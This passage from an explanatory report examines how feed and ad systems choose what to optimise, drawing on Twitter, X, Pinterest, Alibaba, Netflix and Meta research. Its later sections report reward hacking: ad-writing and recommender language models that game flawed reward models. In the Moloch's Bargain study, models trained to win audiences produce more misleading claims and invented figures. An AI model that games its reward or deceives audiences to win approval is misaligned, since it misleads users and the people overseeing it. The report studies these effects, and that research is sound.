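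The users then rated all of these tweets in random order. They said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet affected their own view of each side.

The chronological tweets are needed for comparison because a feed full of angry tweets might only mean that its owner follows angry people. If the ranked tweets are angrier than the newest ones from followed accounts, the owner's choice of whom to follow does not fully explain the anger.

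Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average ranked tweet had a higher rating than about 68 percent of the chronological ones.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
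| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. Reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD).

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. It made people a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers, so they are hard to attribute to readers misjudging an author's mood.

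The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, including some they would normally have scrolled past. The effect on what people wanted is small, but it is in the wrong direction for a system meant to select political tweets to suit each person.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to build a third feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, with ties broken at random.

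This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. It was less hostile mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Most of the partisan tweets that disappeared came from the other side. The feed did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

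Ranking by stated preference solved one problem but risked another, since people may say they want a feed that confirms what they already believe. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. In politics, people may favour their own side even when they stop to think about it.

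The team also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Ties matter because there are only three possible scores. If someone wants to see 14 of 20 tweets, the tie-breaker determines which ten of the 14 appear. This version had far fewer hostile tweets and did not show people more from their own side. But the researchers chose the rule, so this is another case of someone deciding what should count besides the user's wishes.

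The result might also differ on a real platform. Ranking had already selected about half of the twenty tweets for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A system choosing from millions of tweets might find opponents whom people are happy to read.

### Do clicks reveal what people want?

A defender of engagement ranking could argue that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say. Twitter's tests found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The audit also gives engagement ranking some support, since people liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall. The ranking presumably did reasonably well on sport, jokes and other subjects that have little to do with politics.

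One reply is that much of what a platform records is impulsive behavior. Agan and colleagues argue that biases influence people most when they act quickly and automatically, so a system that learns from pauses or viewing time will also learn those biases. People can linger on a post without wanting to see more like it. Narayanan made the same point when he praised Twitter for apparently not rewarding a pause while scrolling. The August 2026 formula does reward viewing time, at 0.004 points a second, so about two minutes of viewing counts as much as a like.

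Regret is another reason to doubt clicks, as with the YouTube viewers who stayed up watching videos they later considered a waste of time. Milli and colleagues mention a remedy proposed by Agarwal and colleagues, which is to judge recommendations by whether people return to the platform. People decide more slowly whether to return than whether to click, but they also return to habits they would like to break.

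Replies raise a different problem, because people often reply to express disagreement. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking favoured posts at odds with users' values. They suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats on X see many posts they disagree with and reply to argue, and the system learns from those replies to show them more. The data fit this explanation, but the team has not tested it with an experiment.

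According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the team has built a browser extension that reorders a user's feed by the values they report. Epstein warns that such a feed could do little more than echo the user's tastes, the drawback that Milli and colleagues found.

The audit shows that survey answers and clicks differ on political tweets, so a company that ranks these tweets by engagement is choosing clicks over survey answers. It does not prove that the survey answers are more accurate, since people may give the answer that sounds respectable.

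### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit measured reactions to single tweets, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested whether reordering a feed changes how people feel about their political opponents after a week. They recruited 1,256 Americans who used X during the 2024 election campaign, and a browser extension reordered each person's feed as it loaded.

A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that contained at least four of the eight. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw before the experiment. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

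People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The team compares each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among people who saw fewer of these posts and rose by about the same amount among those who saw more. The effect on emotions was gone by the survey after the experiment.

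The study by Piccardi and colleagues is weak evidence that X could demote such posts without losing engagement. It found no significant change in engagement, but with fewer flagged posts, people liked 4.15 percent of posts instead of 4.96 percent and reposted 0.46 percent instead of 0.74 percent. Differences of that size could be chance in a study this small, but they would alarm a company that makes launch decisions based on changes of a fraction of a percent.

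In a larger experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of switching ranking on and off.

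Switching ranking on increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had little effect.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. People with the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Their chronological feed then included posts from accounts they had followed partly because of the ranking.

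This makes the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram less reassuring, because they gave a chronological feed to people who were used to a ranked one. If ranking has lasting effects, an experiment that removes it for three months will miss them. It also means Milli and colleagues may have underestimated the influence of Twitter's ranking, because the ranking had already shaped the lists of accounts behind their chronological feeds.

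The effect appeared in people's opinions on current issues but not in their party allegiance. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party allegiance may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, so a feed with a different slant might have shifted opinions in another direction or not at all.

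Both experiments and the audit took place before October 2025, when Musk said that X would move its ranking to Grok, so they are evidence about the older system. Researchers would have to run new measurements to find out whether the new one also favours angry or conservative posts.

### What the code leaves out

Outsiders can't answer that question from the published code, because the transformer learned its forecasts from X's data. X has released a small, two-layer trained version of the model, and Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that outsiders could run parts of the August release (Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, notes that it omits the live model's trained values. Outsiders therefore know to multiply the chance that someone will copy a link by 20, but they don't know what chance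 the live model would give.

Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever else its designers take into account. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that this has happened at X because populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and disinformation, and the model has learned to favour such posts. The model could learn this without any mention of politics in the code. The 2023 experiment makes the argument plausible, but reading the code can neither confirm nor refute it.

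Published weights also go out of date. Narayanan points out that in 2023 Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because it adjusted them so often, and it changed the public file soon after the release. Publishing a file doesn't prove that X's servers use the same weights.

Even an accurate weight is a poor guide to how many people will see a post. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns against taking this as two to four times the audience, because audience size depends on which posts compete for each place and how users respond. Twitter could have measured the effect with an A/B test, but the code doesn't contain the result.

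X has been less open about the systems that find rule-breaking and borderline posts. In 2023 Twitter left most of them out of its release because it feared people would use the details to evade its rules. The August 2026 release includes many of the filtering rules, but according to *What's missing*, X replaced several of the cutoffs with a dummy value of 9.99. Readers of the code can therefore see that X hides certain posts, but not how severe a post must be before X hides it. The release also omits the advertising auction, so readers cannot see how X weighs an ad's revenue against the annoyance it causes.

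Outside audits could fill some of these gaps, but they need access to feeds. Milli and colleagues collected chronological tweets through Twitter's API. Narayanan wrote that Twitter had essentially closed the API to research by the time of the 2023 code release. The experiments by Piccardi, Gauthier and their colleagues relied on volunteers who installed browser extensions.

With the August release, X also began to introduce a page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file listing any labels X has applied to their account or posts. This partly addresses the complaint of Instagram's creators, who could not tell whether a photo did poorly because it had been demoted or because it was dull.

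## Pinterest and online shops: letting the system learn the weights

X began using a learned model to make its forecasts but kept setting the weights by hand. On Pinterest, people save pictures and links, called Pins, to themed boards. Pinterest and some Chinese shopping services now let software choose some of their weights, but people still choose the target the software learns from.

Tuning weights by hand takes repeated A/B tests and gives every user the same setting. At Pinterest, it often took weeks to months, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026). Engineers retrain the prediction model often, so weights that suited an old version may not suit the new one. Managers also had to choose among a few test results without seeing what other trade-offs were possible.

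### How Pinterest's system chooses weights

The new system sets the weights each time someone loads the home feed. It uses one-step reinforcement learning, which counts only what the user does with that list of Pins and ignores later visits.

The state, or what the system knows before it acts, consists of the user's profile and interests, their recent actions, and details such as the device and the time. The action is a pair of weights, one for predicted saves and one for predicted views of related Pins, which are shown to someone who has opened another Pin. These two predictions make up almost 90 percent of the ranking score. Each weight can take seven values, so there are 49 possible pairs. All other weights stay fixed. The reward is two numbers, each 0 or 1, which record whether the user saved at least one Pin and whether they saw at least one related Pin.

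To collect training data, Pinterest gives up to 1.25 percent of requests one of the 49 pairs at random. Without the random choice, the system might give high save weights mainly to keen savers, and those weights would then look better than they are. A neural network learns from two weeks of these logs to estimate the chance of a save and the chance of a related-Pin view under each pair. The system then uses the pair with the highest value of

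α × P(related-Pin view) + (1 − α) × P(save)

Suppose one pair of weights gives a 40 percent chance of a related-Pin view and a 10 percent chance of a save, while a second pair gives 47 percent and 8 percent. The first pair scores higher when α is 0.21, by 0.163 to 0.162, but the second scores higher when α is 0.24, by 0.174 to 0.172.

Managers set α, which determines how much a save counts relative to a related-Pin view. A save counts as much as about 3.2 related-Pin views when α is 0.24, and about 4.9 when it is 0.17. The network estimates the two probabilities separately, so managers can change α without retraining it.

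To show them the options, the team tried 25 values of α on another week of random logs. For each value, it used only the requests where the random pair matched the one the system would have chosen, and counted the saves and related-Pin views that followed. This gave an estimate of the Pareto frontier. The team then tested three values from the frontier live for two weeks, each on 1 percent of home feed traffic.

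| α | Related-Pin views | Saves | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | −0.21% | +2.26% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | −0.04% | +1.35% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.30% | +0.66% | +0.13% |

A successful session is one with at least one important positive action, such as a save. Predictions based on the logs got the order of the three settings right on both measures, but got the size of some changes wrong. At 0.24, for example, the predicted increase in related-Pin views was 1.18 percent, about four times the actual gain.

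People at Pinterest still make these choices:

- which actions earn a reward, and that two saves count the same as 200
- which weights the system may change, and how far (from 10 to 200 for saves and from 1 to 30 for related-Pin views)
- the value of α, and whether different groups of users get different values
- the guardrails on other measures, including negative feedback.

The last choice matters most for unpleasant content. Negative feedback is a guardrail and not part of the reward, so reducing complaints that are already within the limit does not increase the reward.

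### The same learner with different rewards

Pinterest had already tried learned weights on its ads, where a leadership team from several departments traditionally set the weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the learning method the same and changed the reward. The table shows results for the part of the traffic that used the learned weights. The conversion rate is how often ads led to purchases, sign-ups or similar actions.

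| Reward | Revenue | CTR | Clicks lasting over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and clicks | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Mix adjusted to the type of ad | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

The revenue-only system raised revenue, as it was rewarded for doing, but conversions fell by 6.29 percent. Advertisers who get fewer sales may later lower their bids, but the reward covers only the immediate result.

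Pinterest preferred the last version, in which the team set the mix by hand. For ads meant to bring clicks, the coefficients were 1 for a click and 0.5 for a long click. For ads meant to bring sales, they were 0.1 for a click, 0.4 for a long click and 0.5 for a conversion. These weights replaced a larger set that was also picked by hand.

### One method and four goals in product search

The clearest demonstration comes from Taobao and Tmall, online shops owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *DCEO*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) wanted search results that would increase what each user spends over several days. That total is measured per user, but ranking requires a score for each item. If someone sees 200 products and buys one, the total doesn't show which of the other 199 contributed to the spending.

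The method starts from 17 existing predictions about each product, such as the chance of a click, the chance of a purchase after a click, and the value of the sale. A neural network called the actor looks at the user and the search, then gives each prediction a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to one:

item score = Σ w_m × v_m

where v_m is a prediction and w_m its weight. The software averages this score over everything the user was shown that day and adjusts the average to what it would be for 100 items. The result, P, describes how good the user's search results were according to the current weights.

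A different network, the critic, learns to predict the user's spending over four days from P and from what the shop knows about the user. The training procedure then raises P by 5 percent and calculates how much the predicted spending changes:

effect = (spending at 1.05P − spending at P) / spending at P

Both spending figures are averages over users. The actor adjusts its weights to maximise the increase. This signal is unstable on its own, so the team added a simpler one that favours weights that give a higher P than expected to users who spend more than expected.

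The method looks for an effect on spending because something that predicts spending well can be a poor way to increase it. Rich customers tend to see expensive products and also spend more, but showing everyone expensive products might not raise sales. When the team trained the actor only to predict high spending, the critic estimated that a 5 percent rise in P would raise sales by 2.2 percent. With the full method, the estimate was 5.3 percent.

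Zhang and colleagues then changed only the final goal. The next table gives the average weights the actor learned. Purchase values are presumably in yuan.

| Goal over four days | Click | Purchase over 10, after a click | Purchase over 30, 100 or 1,000, after a click | All other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Number of purchases | 0.531 | 0.256 | 0.000 | 0.213 |
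| Sales value | 0.404 | 0.154 | 0.389 | 0.053 |
| Purchases + 0.1 × sales value | 0.407 | 0.056 | 0.388 | 0.149 |

When the goal is clicks, the system learns to put almost all the weight on clicks. When the goal is purchases, that weight falls by nearly half. The system gives weight to the chance that a purchase will be expensive only when the goal includes sales value.

These differences can reverse a ranking. The team rescaled its predictions so that each averages about 0.1. Suppose a phone case with a striking picture scores 0.20 for clicks and 0.05 for expensive purchases, while a winter coat scores 0.12 for clicks and 0.20 for expensive purchases. Their other scores are all 0.10. Using the average weights for each goal, the case wins by 0.20 to 0.12 when the goal is clicks and by 0.15 to 0.11 when it is purchases, but the coat wins by 0.15 to 0.12 when it is sales value. The predictions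 for the two products are the same in all three cases, and no amount of data on shoppers could determine which goal the shop should choose.

The 0.1 in the last row of the table is another choice. A purchase worth 100 adds 1 to this goal as a purchase and 10 as sales value, which is probably why the weights for this goal are so close to those for sales value alone.

The time window also affects the weights. When the goal was sales value, the weight on clicks was 0.331 for a one-day window, 0.379 for two days, 0.417 for three and 0.404 for four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clicks lead people to explore more products and that some of the benefit comes later. Four days is too short to capture many returned goods, or a customer who stops shopping there after a bad purchase. A longer window would capture more of these but slow the learning. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and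 colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by combining early signs with whatever delayed results have arrived.

In a 41-day live test, the learned score raised sales value by 0.36 percent, clicks by 0.36 percent and purchases by 0.12 percent, compared with using the shop's usual estimate of sales per showing. The score was added as one term, with a fixed weight, to a formula whose other weights did not change.

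The test shows that the score is useful, but it does not confirm the critic's estimate of cause and effect. The critic learns from ordinary records, in which someone planning a wedding may see many expensive products and spend a lot regardless of how the results are ranked. If the shop can't tell from its data that the person is planning a wedding, the critic may attribute the spending to the search results.

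None of the 17 predictions concerns complaints, returns or fraud. Even if managers changed the goal to sales minus refunds, the actor could only reweight predictions about clicks, cart additions and purchases, which may not help much in spotting products that people return. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the actor can't recover information missing from the predictions and that choosing the goal requires human oversight.

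### Learning from intentions and return visits

Media companies often pursue a broader goal than sales, such as long-term satisfaction, and look for early signs of it. Netflix's recommender uses plays and thumbs-up ratings as stand-ins for whether members will keep subscribing, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

Netflix (2024) warned that pursuing clicks too hard can promote clickbait. In a process it calls "reward engineering", staff form a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates lasting satisfaction, turn it into a reward, train a system on that reward and run an A/B test. They then start again with a new hypothesis.

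*GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix uses such rewards in a ranker built on a language model. Separate models estimate how strongly each past action, such as playing a film, is linked to returning later or exploring more of the catalogue. Actions with higher estimates count for more in training. Without this weighting, the ranker might favour binge-watching over discovery. Other rewards shift the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts to meet business aims, so the ranker isn't trained on members' satisfaction alone. In a four-week test on about 10 percent of traffic, Netflix's main metric rose by 0.006 percent. The test compared the whole new ranker with the old one, so it didn't measure how much the rewards contributed.

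Meta has tried asking users, right after a recommended video, how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Retentive Relevance*). The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether these helped to predict who would come back the next day. A model was right 78 percent of the time without any survey answers and 83 percent of the time with answers to this question. Asking whether the video was worth the person's time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

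The team trained a simple model to predict how everyone else would answer, much as YouTube does with its satisfaction surveys. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76 percent. It gets a penalty if the chance is below 38 percent, and the penalty grows as the chance falls. People chose the size of the bonus and penalty, and how accurate the predictions had to be at each cutoff.

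In a two-week test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, reports of bad content fell by 1.36 percent and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent. These results are encouraging for a signal that requires no judgement of what a video contains. But Meta favoured this question because it predicts return visits, and the poor performance of "worth your time" suggests that what people value is partly different from what brings them back the next day.

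Meta does use the question about interests elsewhere. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) argues that watch time and engagement miss people's true interests, which can depend on a video's mood, sound and style as well as its topic.

### Learned training weights are not business weights

Some systems learn weights that have nothing to do with how much each action matters. Yan and Li (2025), in *ReAlign*, present a model that rearranges a short list of items just before the user sees it. Like their *SurvEval*, it learns how much each prediction task should count during training. For a task with error L, the model minimises

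e^(−s) × L + s/2

by adjusting s as well as its predictions. The best value of s makes the training weight, e^(−s), equal to 1/(2L), so a task with twice the error gets half the weight. This keeps a noisy task from dominating the training. It would give the same weight to likes and to purchases if they were equally hard to predict.

People still set the business weights, which turn these predictions into an item's value. Yan and Li set the weights equal in their experiments with *SurvEval*, and left learning separate weights for each user to future work.

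Giving every action equal weight is also a decision when a system learns the whole formula. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System*, describe a network that combines predictions for live shopping on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For each action, they measure how often the combined score places an item that got the action above one that didn't. The network learns to maximise the sum of these measures over purchases, comments, follows, likes and long views. An improvement of one percentage point in ordering likes therefore counts as much as the same improvement in ordering purchases. The method increased purchases by 2.6 percent. A company that cared more about comments could give them more weight in the sum and train a different formula.

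### The case for learned rewards

Choosing a goal is still easier than choosing dozens of weights. A manager may have a sensible view on whether four-day sales matter more than clicks, but no idea whether the weight on a click should be 0.4 or 0.5. A learned system gives people a decision they can understand and debate, and Pinterest's chart of trade-offs shows them what they would give up with each option.

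A system that learns its weights can also personalize them, and personal weights seem to account for most of Pinterest's gains. The learned system raised the weight on related-Pin views from 9.1 to 11.83 on average. To test whether the average weights alone would produce the gains, Zhou and colleagues gave another group of users fixed weights that matched the learned averages. Saves fell by 0.24 percent with the fixed weights and rose by 0.12 percent with the personal ones. Successful sessions rose by 0.02 percent with the fixed weights and by 0.11 percent with the personal ones.

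Correction can also be faster. Pinterest can change α or return to the old weights through a settings file, whereas a new set of hand-tuned weights might need months of tests. This would help most when a company knows what it wants to change. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, but much of that delay came from disagreement and caution among its staff, which a faster way to change the weights would not have removed.

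A longer-term goal can also justify changes that reduce clicks. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest's past attempts to make recommendations more varied cut clicks and saves by more than 1 percent. If variety brings people back, a system trained on return visits could learn this.

### Return visits can reward compulsion

Pinterest's attempt to find early signs of retention shows how hard it is to tell a service people value from a habit they would like to break. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team looked for behaviour that came before this change.

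When the team controlled for how many Pins people had seen, those who clicked more were less likely to become regular users, although they had seemed more likely to before the adjustment. Saves and long chains of related Pins remained good signs. The team therefore built a reward that adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, and a penalty for Pins that people close within about a second. This is a better target than clicks because it discourages pictures that attract a tap and then disappoint.

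But the reasoning behind it is that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and longer sessions to faster returns. Someone who had just opened and saved a Pin on the home feed went on to view an average of 7.8 more feeds, compared with 4.45 for someone who was only browsing. After sessions of more than five minutes, people typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues note that these are correlations. Even if the links were causal, longer sessions and faster returns would not distinguish someone planning a kitchen from someone who can't put the phone down.

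*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), which simulates social media users who can become addicted, also notes that reinforcement learning has trouble telling prolonged use from healthy use. A theory by Anwar and Hardt, summarised in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), explains why a system might exploit this limitation. If tempting items are not the ones that serve people's long-term interests, a system can raise engagement by steering people towards the tempting ones.

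Personal weights may make this worse. Pinterest's ad system learned to give clicks a higher weight for people who click often. Most of them probably see more ads they like as a result, but someone who finds lurid ads hard to resist sees more lurid ads.

Data from a campaign meant to help users could also help a recommender find new ways to increase use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that temporarily changed what people saw to improve their welfare. People responded in new ways, and the recommender then behaved as if it had learned from those responses.

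A company could rely more on people's deliberate choices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls settings and other user controls the most robust evidence of long-term value where they exist. But only a fraction of users use these controls, so a system trained on such choices would have to guess what everyone else would choose.

### Averages hide rare harms

Suppose a type of video seriously harms 1,000 of a platform's 10 million users, and all of them leave for good. If they were typical users, sessions per user would fall by 0.01 percent. The margin of error for sessions in Meta's two-week test was 0.026 percentage points, so a test that precise would probably not detect the loss. The harm would be even harder to detect if those users stayed, and a reward based on return visits would count their visits as a success.

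A total can also hide larger losses if other people gain. Pinterest tested different values of α for three groups: people who save often, other fairly active people, and everyone else. With the balanced setting, total saves rose by 0.36 percent. They rose by 3.36 percent among the fairly active users and fell by 1.42 percent among the least active. Fewer saves are hardly a serious harm, and the least active users did see more related Pins. But a manager who looked only at the total would not know that the setting had increased saves in one group and reduced them in another.

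If a reward adds up ordinary actions, a rare disaster counts only as much as it changes those actions. More data would make small effects easier to see, but a rare, severe harm would still need a weight that reflects its severity, or a separate limit.

### When a system exploits its learned reward

Goodhart's law applies to learned rewards as well as to clicks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, studied language models that recommend products. A separate model, trained on people's past choices, scored each recommendation, and the language model learned to get high scores.

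In Amazon data on beauty products, the share of users whose next choice was among the ten recommended items hardly changed, from 8.51 to 8.43 percent. But the number of different products that the system ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. Across two product categories and two versions of the system, this number fell by 36 to 80 percent. Users whose next choice was a product of middling popularity fared worst, with 9 to 56 percent fewer correct recommendations.

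The scoring model by itself was not the problem, since it put 3,407 different beauty products first when it ranked them directly. Each of its scores combines the product's average score, which is the same for everyone, with a part that depends on the user. Suppose a shampoo scores 8 on average and 8.5 for one user, while a face cream scores 3 on average and 6 for that user. The shampoo scores higher, although the cream suits this user unusually well. A language model can get high rewards by recommending products like the shampoo to nearly everyone. When the team trained the language model on the average part alone, it put only 32 different products first.

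Li and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting each product's average score. The shampoo then gets 0.5 and the cream 3. The number of different products in first place rose to 1,830, while the share of correct recommendations fell to 8.13 percent. In a feed, the same correction would remove the advantage of a racy picture that scores well with almost everyone, but also that of an item almost everyone would be glad to see.

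## Advertising text written by language models trained on clicks

A ranking system can only choose among existing items, even if it learns its own weights, as Pinterest's does. Some companies now also use clicks to train language models that write advertising text, so the reward affects what the ad says as well as where it appears.

Suppose a shop is selling mattresses at 20 percent off and writes two ads, one that only mentions the sale and one that states the discount. A ranking system can show whichever ad gets more clicks. A language model can also write a new ad that says the discount is 70 percent. If the model is rewarded only for clicks and that claim gets more of them, training makes the model more likely to write such claims, whether or not they are true.

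### How Meta trained AdLlama

Text Generation, a feature of Meta's ad manager, suggests other versions of an ad that an advertiser has written. The advertiser can edit them, ignore them or run up to five versions at once. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama for this feature.

The team started from a small version of Meta's language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Meta had already trained it to imitate good rewrites of ads, some written by people and some by a larger model. That training used no data on how ads performed.

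To bring in clicks, the team built a reward model, which gives a piece of text a score. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture, title and audience, so the team could attribute a difference in CTR to the text. It collected about 7 million pairs of such texts, each shown at least 2,000 times, and trained the reward model to give the one with the higher CTR a higher score. If two texts score r₁ and r₂, the estimated chance that the first has the higher CTR is

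1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being the better one, and a lead of 0.7 raises a text's chance to about 67 percent. On new pairs, the reward model scored the better text higher only about 57 percent of the time. Many of the errors are probably due to chance, because at a CTR of 3 percent and 2,000 showings each, two equally good texts would typically differ by about half a percentage point.

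The language model then practised rewriting ads, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to maximise

reward model's score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's wording has moved from the starting model's. The team penalized length because the model tended to write overly long ads.

After enough training, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive while their scores kept rising, because the language model was exploiting flaws in the reward model. To choose a version from before this happened, the team used another reward model trained on different data and asked people to compare a small number of texts. These human judgements were not part of the reward.

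### What the ten-week test measured

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 American advertisers and the imitation model to the rest. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher CTR, roughly 3.3 percent instead of 3.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is wide, from about 0.7 to 13 percent.

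Advertisers with AdLlama made no more ads than those without it, but they used more versions, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the text. The extra versions may also explain part of the rise in CTR, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best and had more to choose from.

The paper reports clicks, impressions, CTR and the numbers of ads and versions. It does not report how often the ads made false claims, broke Meta's rules, or led people to hide or report them. It also does not report sales, which the team considered the true goal but found too rare to learn from. Its discussion of limitations mentions creativity, tone and variety, but not accuracy.

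Advertisers had to approve each version, which gives some protection against mistakes about their products. It gives less protection against exaggeration, since advertisers want the extra clicks, and none against scammers.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes CTOP, an Alibaba system that writes product titles for ads on a large shopping platform. Titles that a language model wrote from simple instructions had a click-through rate (CTR) 9.83 percent lower than human-written ones. The team therefore generated five titles for each of 200,000 products by imitating successful examples, and showed them alongside the human titles for two weeks. It then trained the model on about 500,000 pairs in which a generated title had the higher CTR. A pair counted for more if the gap in CTR was large, and for half as much if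 a parallel test did not confirm the result.

Since late 2024, CTOP has raised click-through rate by 1.11 percent and revenue per thousand showings by 1.02 percent across the platform, compared with human-written titles. Many of the human titles were stuffed with keywords, so some of the gain may come from clearer writing. The main results don't measure accuracy or complaints.

### Models trained to win an audience

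El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

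For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty customers, voters or users, who each explained what they thought and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, and a larger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems. The table shows the results for models trained with text feedback, which won slightly more often on average than the other trained models. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

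| Task and model | Win rate | Misleading claims (sales) or invented figures (other tasks) | Populist language (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |
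| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. El and Zou call invented figures "disinformation", but their test counts any number missing from the source, including harmless ones.

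The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different methods of training Llama. The method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in invented figures.

Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. The 14 percent rise is from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 out of 1,024. In three checks of the untrained model, GPT-4o counted between 18 and 26 misleading pitches, so this rise could be noise. The increase in Qwen's social media posts with invented figures is much clearer, from about 17 to 49. But Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after training, although they won more often.

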